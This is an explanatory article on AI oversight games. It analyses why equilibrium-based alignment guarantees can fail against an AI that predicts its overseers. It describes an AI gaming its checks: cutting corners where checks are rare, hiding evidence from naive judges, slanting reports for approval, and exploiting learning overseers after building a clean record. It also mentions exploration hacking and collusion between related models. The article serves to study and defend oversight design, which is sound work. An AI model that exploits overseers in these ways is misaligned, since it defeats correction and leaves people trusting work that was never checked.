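# Alignment guarantees that assume equilibrium play, and AI systems that can predict their overseers

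## What an equilibrium guarantee promises

In AI safety, an equilibrium guarantee is an argument that an AI system will be honest or safe because every player would choose to behave that way at the equilibrium of some game. The players are usually one or more AI systems and an overseer, which can be a person, a group or a weaker model that checks, judges, pays or contracts with the AI. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one such argument as an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that if the system performs well enough in training, it must be approximately aligned.

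An equilibrium guarantee is attractive because nobody has to infer the AI's motives from its internal workings. The designer sets rules under which a self-interested system does best by behaving well, and relies on training or reasoning to lead the system to that behaviour. But whether behaving well is best for the system depends on how the other players behave, and overseers have habits and blind spots. An AI that can forecast a particular overseer has no reason to play against an idealised one. Such a system, called a predictive agent, forecasts what its counterpart will actually do and chooses the best response to that forecast. Whether a guarantee holds against a predictive agent depends on what it assumes about how every player behaves.

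### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers expressing how much each player wants each outcome of their combined actions. For a trained AI system, the payoffs usually stand for training rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes no claim here about what goes on inside the system. It defines an agent as having an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the agent ever reasons about rewards.

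A player using a pure strategy chooses one action, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among several at random with set probabilities. A player's best response is a strategy that gives that player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and proved that every finite game has at least one if players can use mixed strategies.

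Many games have more than one equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of two players who each earn 2 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing the worse option is also an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by switching alone. A designer who shows that good behaviour is one equilibrium of a game therefore also has to show that the players will play that one.

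Equilibrium play is best justified in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) starts with a betting game. Hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. If Hider uses the left hand with probability y, Chooser can expect y coins from picking left and 2(1 − y) from picking right. Hider minimizes the worst-case expected loss by making these amounts equal, at y = 2/3, where the loss is two thirds of a coin. Chooser can likewise guarantee an expected gain of two thirds of a coin by picking left with probability 2/3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other player can limit it. This amount is called the value of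 the game.

A strategy that secures the value does so against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. This protection is unusually strong, but it doesn't extend to an opponent who can predict the actual choice in each round. A Chooser who could foresee which hand Hider would use each time would collect 4/3 of a coin per round on average, double the value. Hider also loses the protection by using the wrong probabilities. If Hider uses each hand half the time, Chooser can always pick Hider's right hand and earn an average of one coin per round. The exploitability of Hider's strategy is the excess over the value, here a third of a coin.

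Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so guarantees for trained systems are usually stated for an approximate one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as a state in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Because ε limits only the deviating player's own gain, the loss to someone else can be far larger.

### A worked example: checking an AI's work

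In the 1960s, game theorists began analysing arms control and disarmament as games between an inspector and an inspected party (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). They later applied the same models to auditing and environmental surveillance. A small version of these models fits AI oversight well.

Suppose an AI works through a long series of tasks and can do each one honestly or cut corners. It gains 0 from honest work. If it cuts corners, it gains 1 when the overseer doesn't check and loses 4 when the overseer does. The overseer loses 1 by checking and 10 if corner-cutting goes undetected. A check always catches corner-cutting in time to prevent harm.

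| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| AI works honestly | AI 0, overseer −1 | AI 0, overseer 0 |
| AI cuts corners | AI −4, overseer −1 | AI +1, overseer −10 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the AI is honest, the overseer saves money by not checking. If the overseer does not check, the AI gains by cutting corners. If the AI cuts corners, the overseer should check, and if the overseer checks, the AI should be honest. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player randomizes at the rate that makes the other indifferent between its two options.

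If the overseer checks with probability c, cutting corners gives the AI an expected payoff of (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c, compared with 0 for honest work, so the AI is indifferent when c = 1/5. If the AI cuts corners with probability p, the overseer loses 1 by checking and an average of 10p by not checking, so the overseer is indifferent when p = 1/10. At equilibrium, the overseer therefore checks 20% of cases and the AI cuts corners in 10%. The overseer's expected loss is 1 per case, with 0.2 from checking and 0.8 from the 8% of cases in which the AI cuts corners and isn't checked.

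Agarwal and colleagues analyse a more general game of this type between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to send an answer for closer review. The equilibrium audit rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for a clean result and its reward for a failed audit. Here that is 1 divided by 5. The rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. It is nine in ten if a catch adds 10 to the auditor's payoff, an audit subtracts 1 and there are no false alarms. Because each player's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs, raising the AI's penalty from 4 to 9 halves the equilibrium rate of checking to one in ten but doesn't change how often the AI cuts corners. The AI would cut corners less often if each audit subtracted less from the auditor's payoff.

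The equilibrium also gives the overseer very little security. The textbook chapter *Games in Normal Form* (2008) points out that a mixed equilibrium is always "weak", meaning that at least one player has other strategies with the same expected payoff. If the overseer checks one case in five, the AI's average payoff is 0 whether it cuts corners one time in ten, never or always. If it always does, the overseer's expected loss is 8.2. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would keep the overseer's expected loss from rising above its equilibrium level, but the checking game is not zero-sum, because the overseer loses much more than the AI gains. The overseer's only protection against any behaviour by the AI is to check every case, for a loss of exactly 1 per case. The expected loss at equilibrium is also 1, so an overseer who checks one case in five and trusts the equilibrium takes on risk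 without reducing its average loss.

### How much each solution concept assumes about the others

A solution concept is a rule for predicting how players will play a game. Nash equilibrium is the best known, but there are others, and they differ in how much they require of the other players. The order below runs roughly from least to most demanding, though the requirements also differ in kind.

The least demanding is the dominant strategy, which is best for a player whatever the others do. *Games in Normal Form* illustrates it with two people sharing a network, each of whom can install software that slows down when traffic is heavy or defective software that does not. If both install the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond, and if both install the defective version, each has a delay of 3. If they differ, the user with the defective version has no delay and the other has a delay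 of 4. The defective version is better against either choice, so a rational user installs it whatever they expect the other to do, although both end up worse off than if they had installed the correct version. A dominant-strategy guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about the other players. It can fail only if the player itself misreads its payoffs or does not maximise them. In the checking game, honesty is not dominant because cutting corners is better for the player whenever nobody looks, and an overseer who sees a fifth of the work cannot easily make honesty dominant.

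Ex post equilibrium allows for private information. Strategies form an ex post equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its own strategy, even after learning everything the others privately knew, as long as the others keep to theirs. The AI does not need to guess, for instance, how burdensome the overseer finds checking. But the guarantee applies only if the overseer follows the strategy prescribed for that level of burden.

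In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other responds optimally. Avenhaus and colleagues found that this idea applies naturally to inspection, where the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. Commitment can greatly benefit the inspector. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analysed an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the same randomised schedule it would use anyway, the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain, instead of mixing legal and illegal acts as it would without the commitment. In the checking game, an overseer who commits to checking one case in five can likewise get honest work throughout, which reduces the overseer's loss from 1 to 0.2.

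That result assumes that the AI breaks ties in the overseer's favour, since at a checking rate of exactly one in five it is indifferent. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) drops this assumption and designs audit policies for "pessimistic equilibrium selection", in which ties go against the auditor. In the checking game, the remedy is to check slightly more often. At 21%, the AI would lose 0.05 per case by cutting corners, and the overseer's loss is 0.21. At 19%, the AI gains 0.05 per case by cutting every corner, and the overseer loses 8.29. An approximate best response can also mean very little. With checks at 19%, every possible policy for the AI, from perfect honesty to none, comes within 0.05 of the best it can do. A Stackelberg guarantee does not cover an overseer who announces one checking rate but uses another, and a predictive agent will respond to the rate it expects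 and ignore the announcement.

Nash equilibrium replaces the commitment with correct beliefs. Each player has to best-respond to what the others are actually doing, without having seen it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. With two players, it is enough that both are rational and both are right about the other's choice. With three or more, the conditions are stricter. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a reprint of a 1995 paper by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, requires the players to start from a common prior and to have common knowledge of what each expects the others to do. Critics have long asked how players could come to have such accurate beliefs, and forecasting ability is only half of the answer. A predictive agent may well be right about its overseer, but if the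 overseer is wrong about the agent, the pair need not be at an equilibrium. A Nash guarantee does not cover what either player will do once the other has left the equilibrium.

Bayes-Nash equilibrium adds uncertainty about who the other players are. Each player has a type, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as a full description of the player's attributes, including beliefs about the game and about the others' beliefs. Each player then plays the strategy that does best on average against the types it might face. Suppose that checking lowers the payoff of half of all overseers by 20, so they never check, and lowers the payoff of the other half by the usual 1. In equilibrium, if the AI knows only these proportions, the second group checks two cases in five, the average is again one in five, and the AI cuts corners one time in ten. An AI that can tell the groups apart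 will always cut corners with an overseer who never checks. The guarantee therefore does not cover a player who knows more than the model allows, a type that the designer did not think of, or, as with Nash, anyone who does not play the equilibrium.

### What the main proposals assume

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers, an overseer called the judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The argument that this makes the debaters honest assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each debater plays a best response to the other. It also assumes that the judge favours correct answers reliably enough to make honesty a best response.

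Prediction markets and related scoring rules reward AI forecasters according to how well their forecasts match a later outcome or verdict. The usual argument for them assumes that each forecaster maximises its expected reward, that nobody gains by changing the outcome, and that whoever settles the question does so correctly.

A designer can create incentives by attaching rewards and penalties to the results of checks, as Agarwal and colleagues do with their solver and auditor. The argument assumes that the AI responds to those rewards and penalties as the designer's model predicts, and that the checkers keep checking after the AI starts to look reliable.

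Contracts offer an AI system payment or some other benefit in return for conduct the overseer can verify. Analyses of these contracts typically use a Stackelberg model, so they assume the overseer will enforce the terms as written and the AI will best-respond to them.

### Three ways a guarantee can fail to apply

A theorem about an equilibrium can be correct and still not apply to a particular AI system. This happens most directly when the overseer does not play its equilibrium strategy, which changes the AI's best response. The slip from 21% to 19% is a mild case. People also deviate in patterns, checking some kinds of work and skipping others, and an AI that can tell which cases will go unchecked can do better than the average checking rate suggests. Behavioural models, such as level-k reasoning, in which players think only a few steps ahead, are meant to describe what overseers actually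 do.

Debate has a version of the same problem. Models of debate usually treat the judge as a fixed rule for picking winners, rather than as a player who could choose a bad strategy. Buhl and colleagues expect random misjudgements to average out during training. They are concerned about systematic errors, which a judge repeats on recognisable inputs, for example because certain claims play on bias or emotion. If such inputs exist, the debater's best response is to use them, and the proof that honesty wins does not apply to the actual judge.

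A guarantee can also fail because the game model leaves out some of the AI's actions or payoffs. Suppose that the checks in the worked example miss half of all corner-cutting. The AI's expected payoff from cutting corners is then 1 − 2.5c. If the overseer checks one case in five, the AI still gains an average of 0.5 per case, and the overseer would need to check two in five to remove the incentive. Hidden payoffs cause a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues include a term for the extra benefit an AI model gets from misbehaving, because ordinary training on human feedback can itself reward plausible wrong answers. This term varies over time, and a designer who underestimates it will set the audit rate too low.

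Nash's original theory excluded cooperation between players by assuming that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". That assumption may not hold for two copies of one model on opposite sides of a debate, or for an AI and a closely related model that audits it. A proof that neither gains by deviating alone does not rule out their gaining by deviating together.

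Some guarantees state their requirements on payoffs explicitly. Overman and Bayati study a model in which an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that when the AI gains from acting more autonomously, the human cannot be worse off. The proof requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing strategy. It also requires that deferring disadvantage the AI in a particular sense. They present these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. That is a fair way to use a theorem, but the hard part is then finding out whether a given system's payoffs meet the conditions.

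Finally, training may never reach the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues treat this separately from whether the equilibrium is a good one. Their safety case makes one claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, and another that a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes. Diminishing returns from further training support only the weaker conclusion that the system has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. A much better policy might exist that training never tried. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They do not yet know how to rule it out with confidence, and they call this a major gap.

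The checking game shows that training can miss an equilibrium without any such resistance. When the overseer checks more than one case in five, training pushes the AI towards honesty. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, so the overseer does less of it, the AI again gains by cutting corners, and the rates of checking and corner-cutting can cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mixed equilibrium is in general not a stable attractor, so they adjust the rewards during training. In their coding experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that were attempted and wrong fell from 62% to 29% under adaptive rewards, but stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes. They ran each method only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Convergence also depends on the structure of the game. In Overman and Bayati's potential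 games, players who each independently improve their own payoff are sure to converge on an approximate equilibrium.

More and better training is the right response to poor convergence if the overseer rewards good behaviour. But if the overseer has exploitable habits, more training makes things worse, since a half-trained system may not have found them yet. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues point out that exploring more thoroughly does not necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad.

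## Modelling an overseer who does not play the equilibrium

To work out what a predictive agent could gain, a designer must forecast what the overseer will actually do. Nash equilibrium gives a forecast by assuming that players have correct beliefs about each other and choose the best option given those beliefs. Since the 1990s, behavioural economists have built models that relax one or the other of these assumptions, and have fitted them to data from people playing simple games for money. Most of the players were students and none was overseeing an AI, but the results still indicate how far people deviate from equilibrium, in which direction, and how much someone who predicted these deviations could earn.

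### Players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and picks at random or takes an obvious option. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on, so level k plays s(k) = BR(s(k − 1)), where BR means "best response to". Every player above level 0 does the best they can given their beliefs, but wrongly believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do.

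In the classic test, a guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone else named 100, the winning guess would be about 67, so nobody should guess higher. But if nobody goes above 67, nobody should go above 44 either, and the argument continues down to 0, the only equilibrium. Level-k players stop earlier. If level-0 guesses average 50, level 1 guesses about 33, level 2 guesses about 22, and level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

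In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of the game in a classroom, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. The 67 players' average first-round guess was 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess would have been about 25.

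Guesses fell with practice, and by the fourth round each group's median was between 3 and 10. But Nagel found no sign that players were reasoning more deeply. The most common depth was still two steps from the previous round's average. The groups were moving towards the equilibrium, and anyone who had watched the earlier rounds could still have predicted their guesses fairly well.

Suppose a large group contains 20% level-0 players, whose guesses average 50, 40% level-1 players, who guess 33.3, and 40% level-2 players, who guess 22.2. The average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.4 × 22.2, or about 32.2, and two thirds of that is about 21.5. A predictive agent guesses about 21.5 and wins, while the equilibrium guess of 0 is more than 20 off. A level-3 player, who thinks further ahead than anyone else in the group, guesses 14.8 and also loses, because deeper reasoning does not help much without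 an accurate estimate of the group.

Level-k players have rather odd beliefs, because the deeper they think, the more of the population they overlook. A level-5 player expects to meet only level-4 players, who hardly exist. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a version in which a player who thinks k steps ahead believes the others are a mixture of everyone who thinks fewer steps. The share of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. A k-step player has the relative shares of the shallower thinkers right but ignores everyone else, so the player's belief about the share of h-step thinkers is

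g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

The model has only one parameter to estimate, τ. In 60 games other than guessing games, Camerer and colleagues' median estimate of τ was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a default for new games. At that value, 22% of players do not think strategically, a third think one step ahead, a quarter think two, and about a fifth think three or more. For the guessing game, the model then predicts an average guess of about 33.5 and a winning guess of about 22.

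People vary a good deal around the default. In guessing games, the estimates were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate in one comparison. An overseer with training and a reason to concentrate may therefore be harder to exploit than a student in a classroom. But even the game theorists' guesses averaged 19, so 0 would have been a poor guess against them too.

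Camerer and colleagues also compared what their subjects earned with what a player would have earned by best-responding to various forecasts of the subjects' choices. In 22 games that, like the checking game, have mixed equilibria, the subjects earned 328 units. Best-responding to the equilibrium forecast would have earned 17 units less. Best-responding to the cognitive hierarchy forecast, with τ estimated from other games, would have earned 132 units more than the subjects did, and best-responding to the actual frequencies of their choices would have earned 380 more. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore captures about a third of the available gain, and an agent with better data about the players could capture more.

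Even when equilibrium predicts a group's overall behaviour well, a player can gain from knowing how often the others actually make each choice. In a market-entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, and the number who enter is close to the equilibrium prediction even on a first try. Yet in Camerer and colleagues' entry data, a player who knew the actual choice frequencies would have earned 176 units instead of 118.

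One objection to these experiments is that people may stop early because the guessing game is confusing and the calculation awkward. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to remove this obstacle. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and in the symmetric mixed equilibrium each player expects to earn 20. The table gives the choices of 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory, and what each request would have earned on average against them.

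| Request | Equilibrium share | Actual share | Average earnings against actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Almost three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to three, two and one steps of reasoning. In the model that fitted best, Arad and Rubinstein put 5% of players at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3, and treated about a third of all choices as random errors. Against these students, a predictive agent would ask for 17 and earn 23 shekels on average, while someone who played the equilibrium mixture would earn about 20.3.

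A second version kept the same equilibrium but also paid the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. This made 20 slightly more attractive, and the share asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. The best request moved from 17 to 18, and its average earnings rose to 27.4. Details that don't affect the equilibrium can therefore change an overseer's behaviour and make the overseer easier to exploit. An agent that had learned to forecast from the first version would have kept asking for 17 and earned only 21.4.

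Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow reasoning and little learning when people played repeatedly. Choices under time pressure were closer to the equilibrium, but they think this may be a coincidence. A designer who builds the rules around level-k players still faces the usual constraints. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, showed that fully implementing a single prescribed outcome rule still requires incentive compatibility under many non-equilibrium solution concepts.

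### Players who choose with some error

Quantal response relaxes the other half of the assumption. Players usually choose the better option, but not always, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the standard logit form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how closely the player attends to payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the player approaches a perfect best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, everyone chooses this way and everyone has correct beliefs about how often the others will err.

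The two families of models are compatible. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a broader model in which players choose with error and underestimate how responsive others are to payoffs. In the paper's experiments, players' choices were noisy but responded to payoffs, and in some games players also underestimated how responsive others were. A real overseer probably has both faults.

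They have different consequences for oversight, however. In the checking game, a check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, so a perfectly rational overseer who believes that the AI is always honest never checks. A quantal responder with the same belief checks with probability 1 / (1 + e^β), which is 27% at β = 1 and 12% at β = 2. Deterrence requires a rate of 20%, so only the more careless overseer, at β = 1, deters the AI. Carelessness makes this overseer safer because the mistake is to check when checking seems pointless. When the overseer is suspicious, the model also produces the opposite mistake, failing to check when it matters, and that does not make the overseer safer.

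### What a judge makes of missing evidence

Many overseers rely on the evidence an AI chooses to present instead of inspecting anything themselves. If the AI can withhold evidence but not forge it, there is some theoretical reason to expect it to disclose almost everything. Suppose the quality of a piece of work is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. The AI knows the quality, can either prove it or stay silent, and wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. If the overseer took silence to mean average quality, 50, the AI would disclose everything above 50. The undisclosed work would then average 25, so an overseer who realised this would lower the estimate to 25, and the AI would do better to disclose anything between 25 and 50 as well. Repeating the argument leaves nothing hidden except work of quality 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

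Unravelling requires a judge who carries the reasoning all the way through. If a naive judge always treats silence as a quality of 50, the AI can hide everything below 50, and the judge overestimates the hidden work by 25 points on average. A judge who reasons one step further and treats silence as 25 still overestimates it by 12.5. In general, if a judge treats silence as s, the AI stays silent whenever quality is below s, so the hidden work averages s/2 and the judge is correct only if s is 0.

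Naive judges also affect what sceptical judges see. Suppose a share n of judges read silence as 50, the others know exactly how the AI behaves, and the AI cannot tell them apart. It then hides everything below a threshold t, where disclosure and silence are equally good for it. This means t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2, so t = 100n/(1 + n). With one naive judge in five, the AI hides everything below about 17. If it can tell the judges apart, it shows the sceptics everything and hides everything below 50 from the naive judges, who are the least able to notice, and so gets the greatest possible advantage from them.

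In experiments, people behave much like this AI. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which senders with private information disclosed it to receivers when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, and senders predicted them well enough to exploit this without any special skill at forecasting. According to Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, several disclosure experiments found incomplete unravelling, and a level-k model reproduces the pattern.

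A receiver who learns the true quality after each silence can work out that silence is bad news, but judges of AI systems often never get this feedback about what an omitted test result would have shown. In those cases, judges can apply a rule that treats missing evidence as the worst possible evidence, so they don't have to make the inference themselves. The rule will be unfair to an AI that has no evidence to give.

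### Persuading a judge who makes mistakes

An AI may have finer control over evidence than just the choice to give proof or stay silent. Economists study this in models of Bayesian persuasion, where a sender commits in advance to a policy for what to report in each situation. The receiver knows the policy, updates their beliefs correctly on the report, and then acts. To see what noisy choice changes, suppose 30% of an AI's work is sound. The overseer gains 1 by approving sound work, loses 1 by approving unsound work, and gets 0 by rejecting. The AI wants approval whether or not the work is sound.

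Against a perfectly rational overseer, the AI gives a favourable report on all the sound work and on three sevenths of the unsound work. A favourable report is then right exactly half the time, so the overseer is indifferent between approving and rejecting the work. If the overseer approves when indifferent, 60% of all the work is approved. On average, the overseer does no better than by rejecting everything.

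An overseer who follows quantal response with β = 4 approves work known to be sound 98% of the time, but approves only half the time when indifferent. The same reporting policy therefore wins approval for just 31% of the work. The AI can leave a perfectly rational overseer exactly indifferent, but with this one it does better by leaving a margin, which means being more honest. Its best policy reports favourably on fewer unsound pieces, so that a favourable report is right about 69% of the time, and wins approval for about 37% of the work. The overseer now gains about 0.13 per piece, where the perfectly rational overseer gained nothing.

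Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, analysed this problem for receivers with two possible actions. When the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the best policy for any level of rationality is censorship, in which the sender groups the better states of the world together in one report and reveals each of the worse ones truthfully. The more rational the receiver, the less information the best policy reveals, as in the example. Grouping the worse states together as well makes no difference with a perfectly rational receiver, but with a noisy one it can reduce the sender's payoff by a factor that grows with the number of states.

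Feng and colleagues also asked how much a sender loses by not knowing β. If the sender cares only about approval, the censorship policy designed for a perfectly rational receiver always secures at least half of what the best policy tailored to β would. In the example it secures 31 out of 37. An overseer therefore gets limited protection from hiding how error-prone the judge is from an approval-seeking AI. They proved that if the sender's payoff also depends on the state of the world, no single policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result for every β. Knowing how error-prone the judge is would then be much more valuable to the AI.

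These results generously assume that the overseer, as the receiver, knows the sender's reporting policy, draws the correct conclusion from each report, and errs only in the final choice. An AI can gain more from a judge who also misreads the reports, such as the naive judge who takes silence to mean average quality.

### Checks that follow a pattern

In the checking game, an AI that cuts corners has an expected payoff of 1 − 5c when the overseer checks a fraction c of cases, so it is indifferent when c is 20%. Suppose the overseer checks 20% of cases overall, but checks 35% of the half that look important and 5% of the half that look routine.

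An AI that cannot tell important-looking cases from routine ones faces a 20% chance of a check and has nothing to gain by cutting corners. An AI that can tell them apart would lose 0.75 per case by cutting corners in the important-looking half, so it works honestly there. It gains 0.75 per case by cutting corners in the routine half, so it does so in all of those cases. The overseer loses 0.35 per case in the important-looking half, all from checking. In the routine half, the overseer loses 0.05 per case from checking and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from undetected corner-cutting. The average loss is (0.35 + 9.55)/2 = 4.95 per case, compared with 1 at equilibrium.

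Raising the average checking rate does not solve the problem by itself. If the overseer checked 95% of the important-looking cases and 15% of the routine ones, the average would be 55%, nearly three times the equilibrium rate. The AI would still cut corners throughout the routine half, and the overseer would lose 4.8 per case. Deterrence depends on the lowest checking rate that the AI can recognise, which a reported average does not show.

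Because the average checking rate is exactly at the threshold, the AI can gain from any forecast better than chance. Suppose that, with the original rates of 35% and 5%, the AI can only guess which half a case belongs to and is right 60% of the time. When it guesses "routine", the chance of a check is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%, which is still below the threshold of one in five, so it cuts corners. It gains only 0.075 per case on average, but the overseer loses 4.35, not much less than with perfect recognition. Raising the average rate above the threshold helps against weak forecasts. With rates of 40% and 10%, the AI would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to gain anything.

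The overseer can restore deterrence by checking slightly more than one in five cases in every class that the AI can recognise. Checking 21% of each class brings the overseer's loss down to 0.21. The overseer may not know which classes the AI can recognise, but drawing cases at random from the whole stream gives every class the same expected rate, including classes nobody has thought of. The overseer can then add checks on work that looks risky, as long as they don't replace the random ones.

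The required rate also depends on how much the AI gains by cutting corners. If it gains 2 instead of 1 in some class of work, and still loses 4 when caught, the threshold for that class is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three. A uniform rate of 21% would not deter corner-cutting there.

### When a forecast gains the AI nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, a minimax strategy, such as Hider's in the coin game, guarantees a player the value of the game even if the opponent knows the strategy. Understanding Hider's psychology does not help Chooser, because that psychology plays no part in the strategy.

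Random checking works as a protection only if nobody can predict the individual draws. An overseer who decides in their head, case by case, whether to check "at random" may fall into patterns. They can easily use a random number generator instead, provided the AI cannot see or infer its output. The draw must also happen after the AI has finished the work, or at least stay hidden until then.

Exploiting a forecast can also be risky for the forecaster. A Chooser who always picks the right hand, to exploit a Hider who uses both hands equally often, gets nothing if Hider notices and switches to the left. The minimax strategy would have guaranteed two thirds of a coin on average. An AI that is unsure of its forecast may therefore stay closer to the minimax strategy. The overseer can't rely on this caution in the checking game, where an AI that acts on a forecast of no check loses 4 if it is wrong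 and gains 1 if it is right. The AI therefore gains on average by acting on any forecast that puts the chance of a check below one in five.

Most oversight games are not zero-sum, so guarding against prediction can substantially lower the overseer's payoff. In the checking game, committing to a 21% checking rate takes much less effort than checking everything, but it relies on the payoffs assumed in the model.

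### Overseers who learn from experience

Overseers usually meet the same AI system many times and adjust as they go. This helps against an AI with fixed habits, but an AI that can predict how the overseer learns can steer that learning. William Press and Freeman Dyson demonstrated this in 2012 with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson proved that one player, acting alone, can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores.

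For example, a player can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating while the other defected, 7/26 after defecting while the other cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. The first player's gain above 1 is then three times the other's, whatever the other does. A learner that tries to improve its own score ends up cooperating every time, because this is the best response. It then averages about 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7, whereas each would average 3 if both always cooperated. The learner can escape only by recognizing the extortion and refusing to cooperate, which holds both players to 1 until the extortioner gives in.

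Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied learners of a broad and popular class in any repeated game. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does about as well as it would have done by always playing whichever single action turned out best. Formally, if the learner plays a(t) in round t and the opponent plays b(t), then

(1/T) [max over a of Σ u(a, b(t)) − Σ u(a(t), b(t))]

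tends to zero, or below it, as the number of rounds T grows. This sounds like a good standard for an overseer. But Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can always secure at least its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner, meaning what it would get if it could commit to a strategy first. In the checking game, commitment was the overseer's great advantage. An overseer who merely learns hands that advantage to the AI.

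Suppose the overseer chooses whichever option, checking or not checking, would have lost less in total over past cases. The AI works honestly for 900 cases. Always checking would have lost 900 and never checking would have lost nothing, so the overseer doesn't check. The AI then cuts corners in every case. Each case now adds 10 to the total loss from not checking and only 1 to the total loss from checking, so the totals are equal after 100 more cases. Over the 1,000 cases, the AI has gained 100, or 0.1 per case, instead of the 0 it gets at equilibrium. It could also get just under 0.1 per case by steadily cutting corners in slightly less than a tenth of cases, since the overseer would never find checking worthwhile.

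The overseer has lost 1,000, or 1 per case, which is no worse than at equilibrium and far better than the 4.95 per case lost with patterned checks. A no-regret overseer can never do much worse than this in the long run, because always checking loses exactly 1 per case. But the average does not reflect when failures happen, and a hundred in a row, just after the AI has built up a perfect record, could be much more harmful than the same number spread out.

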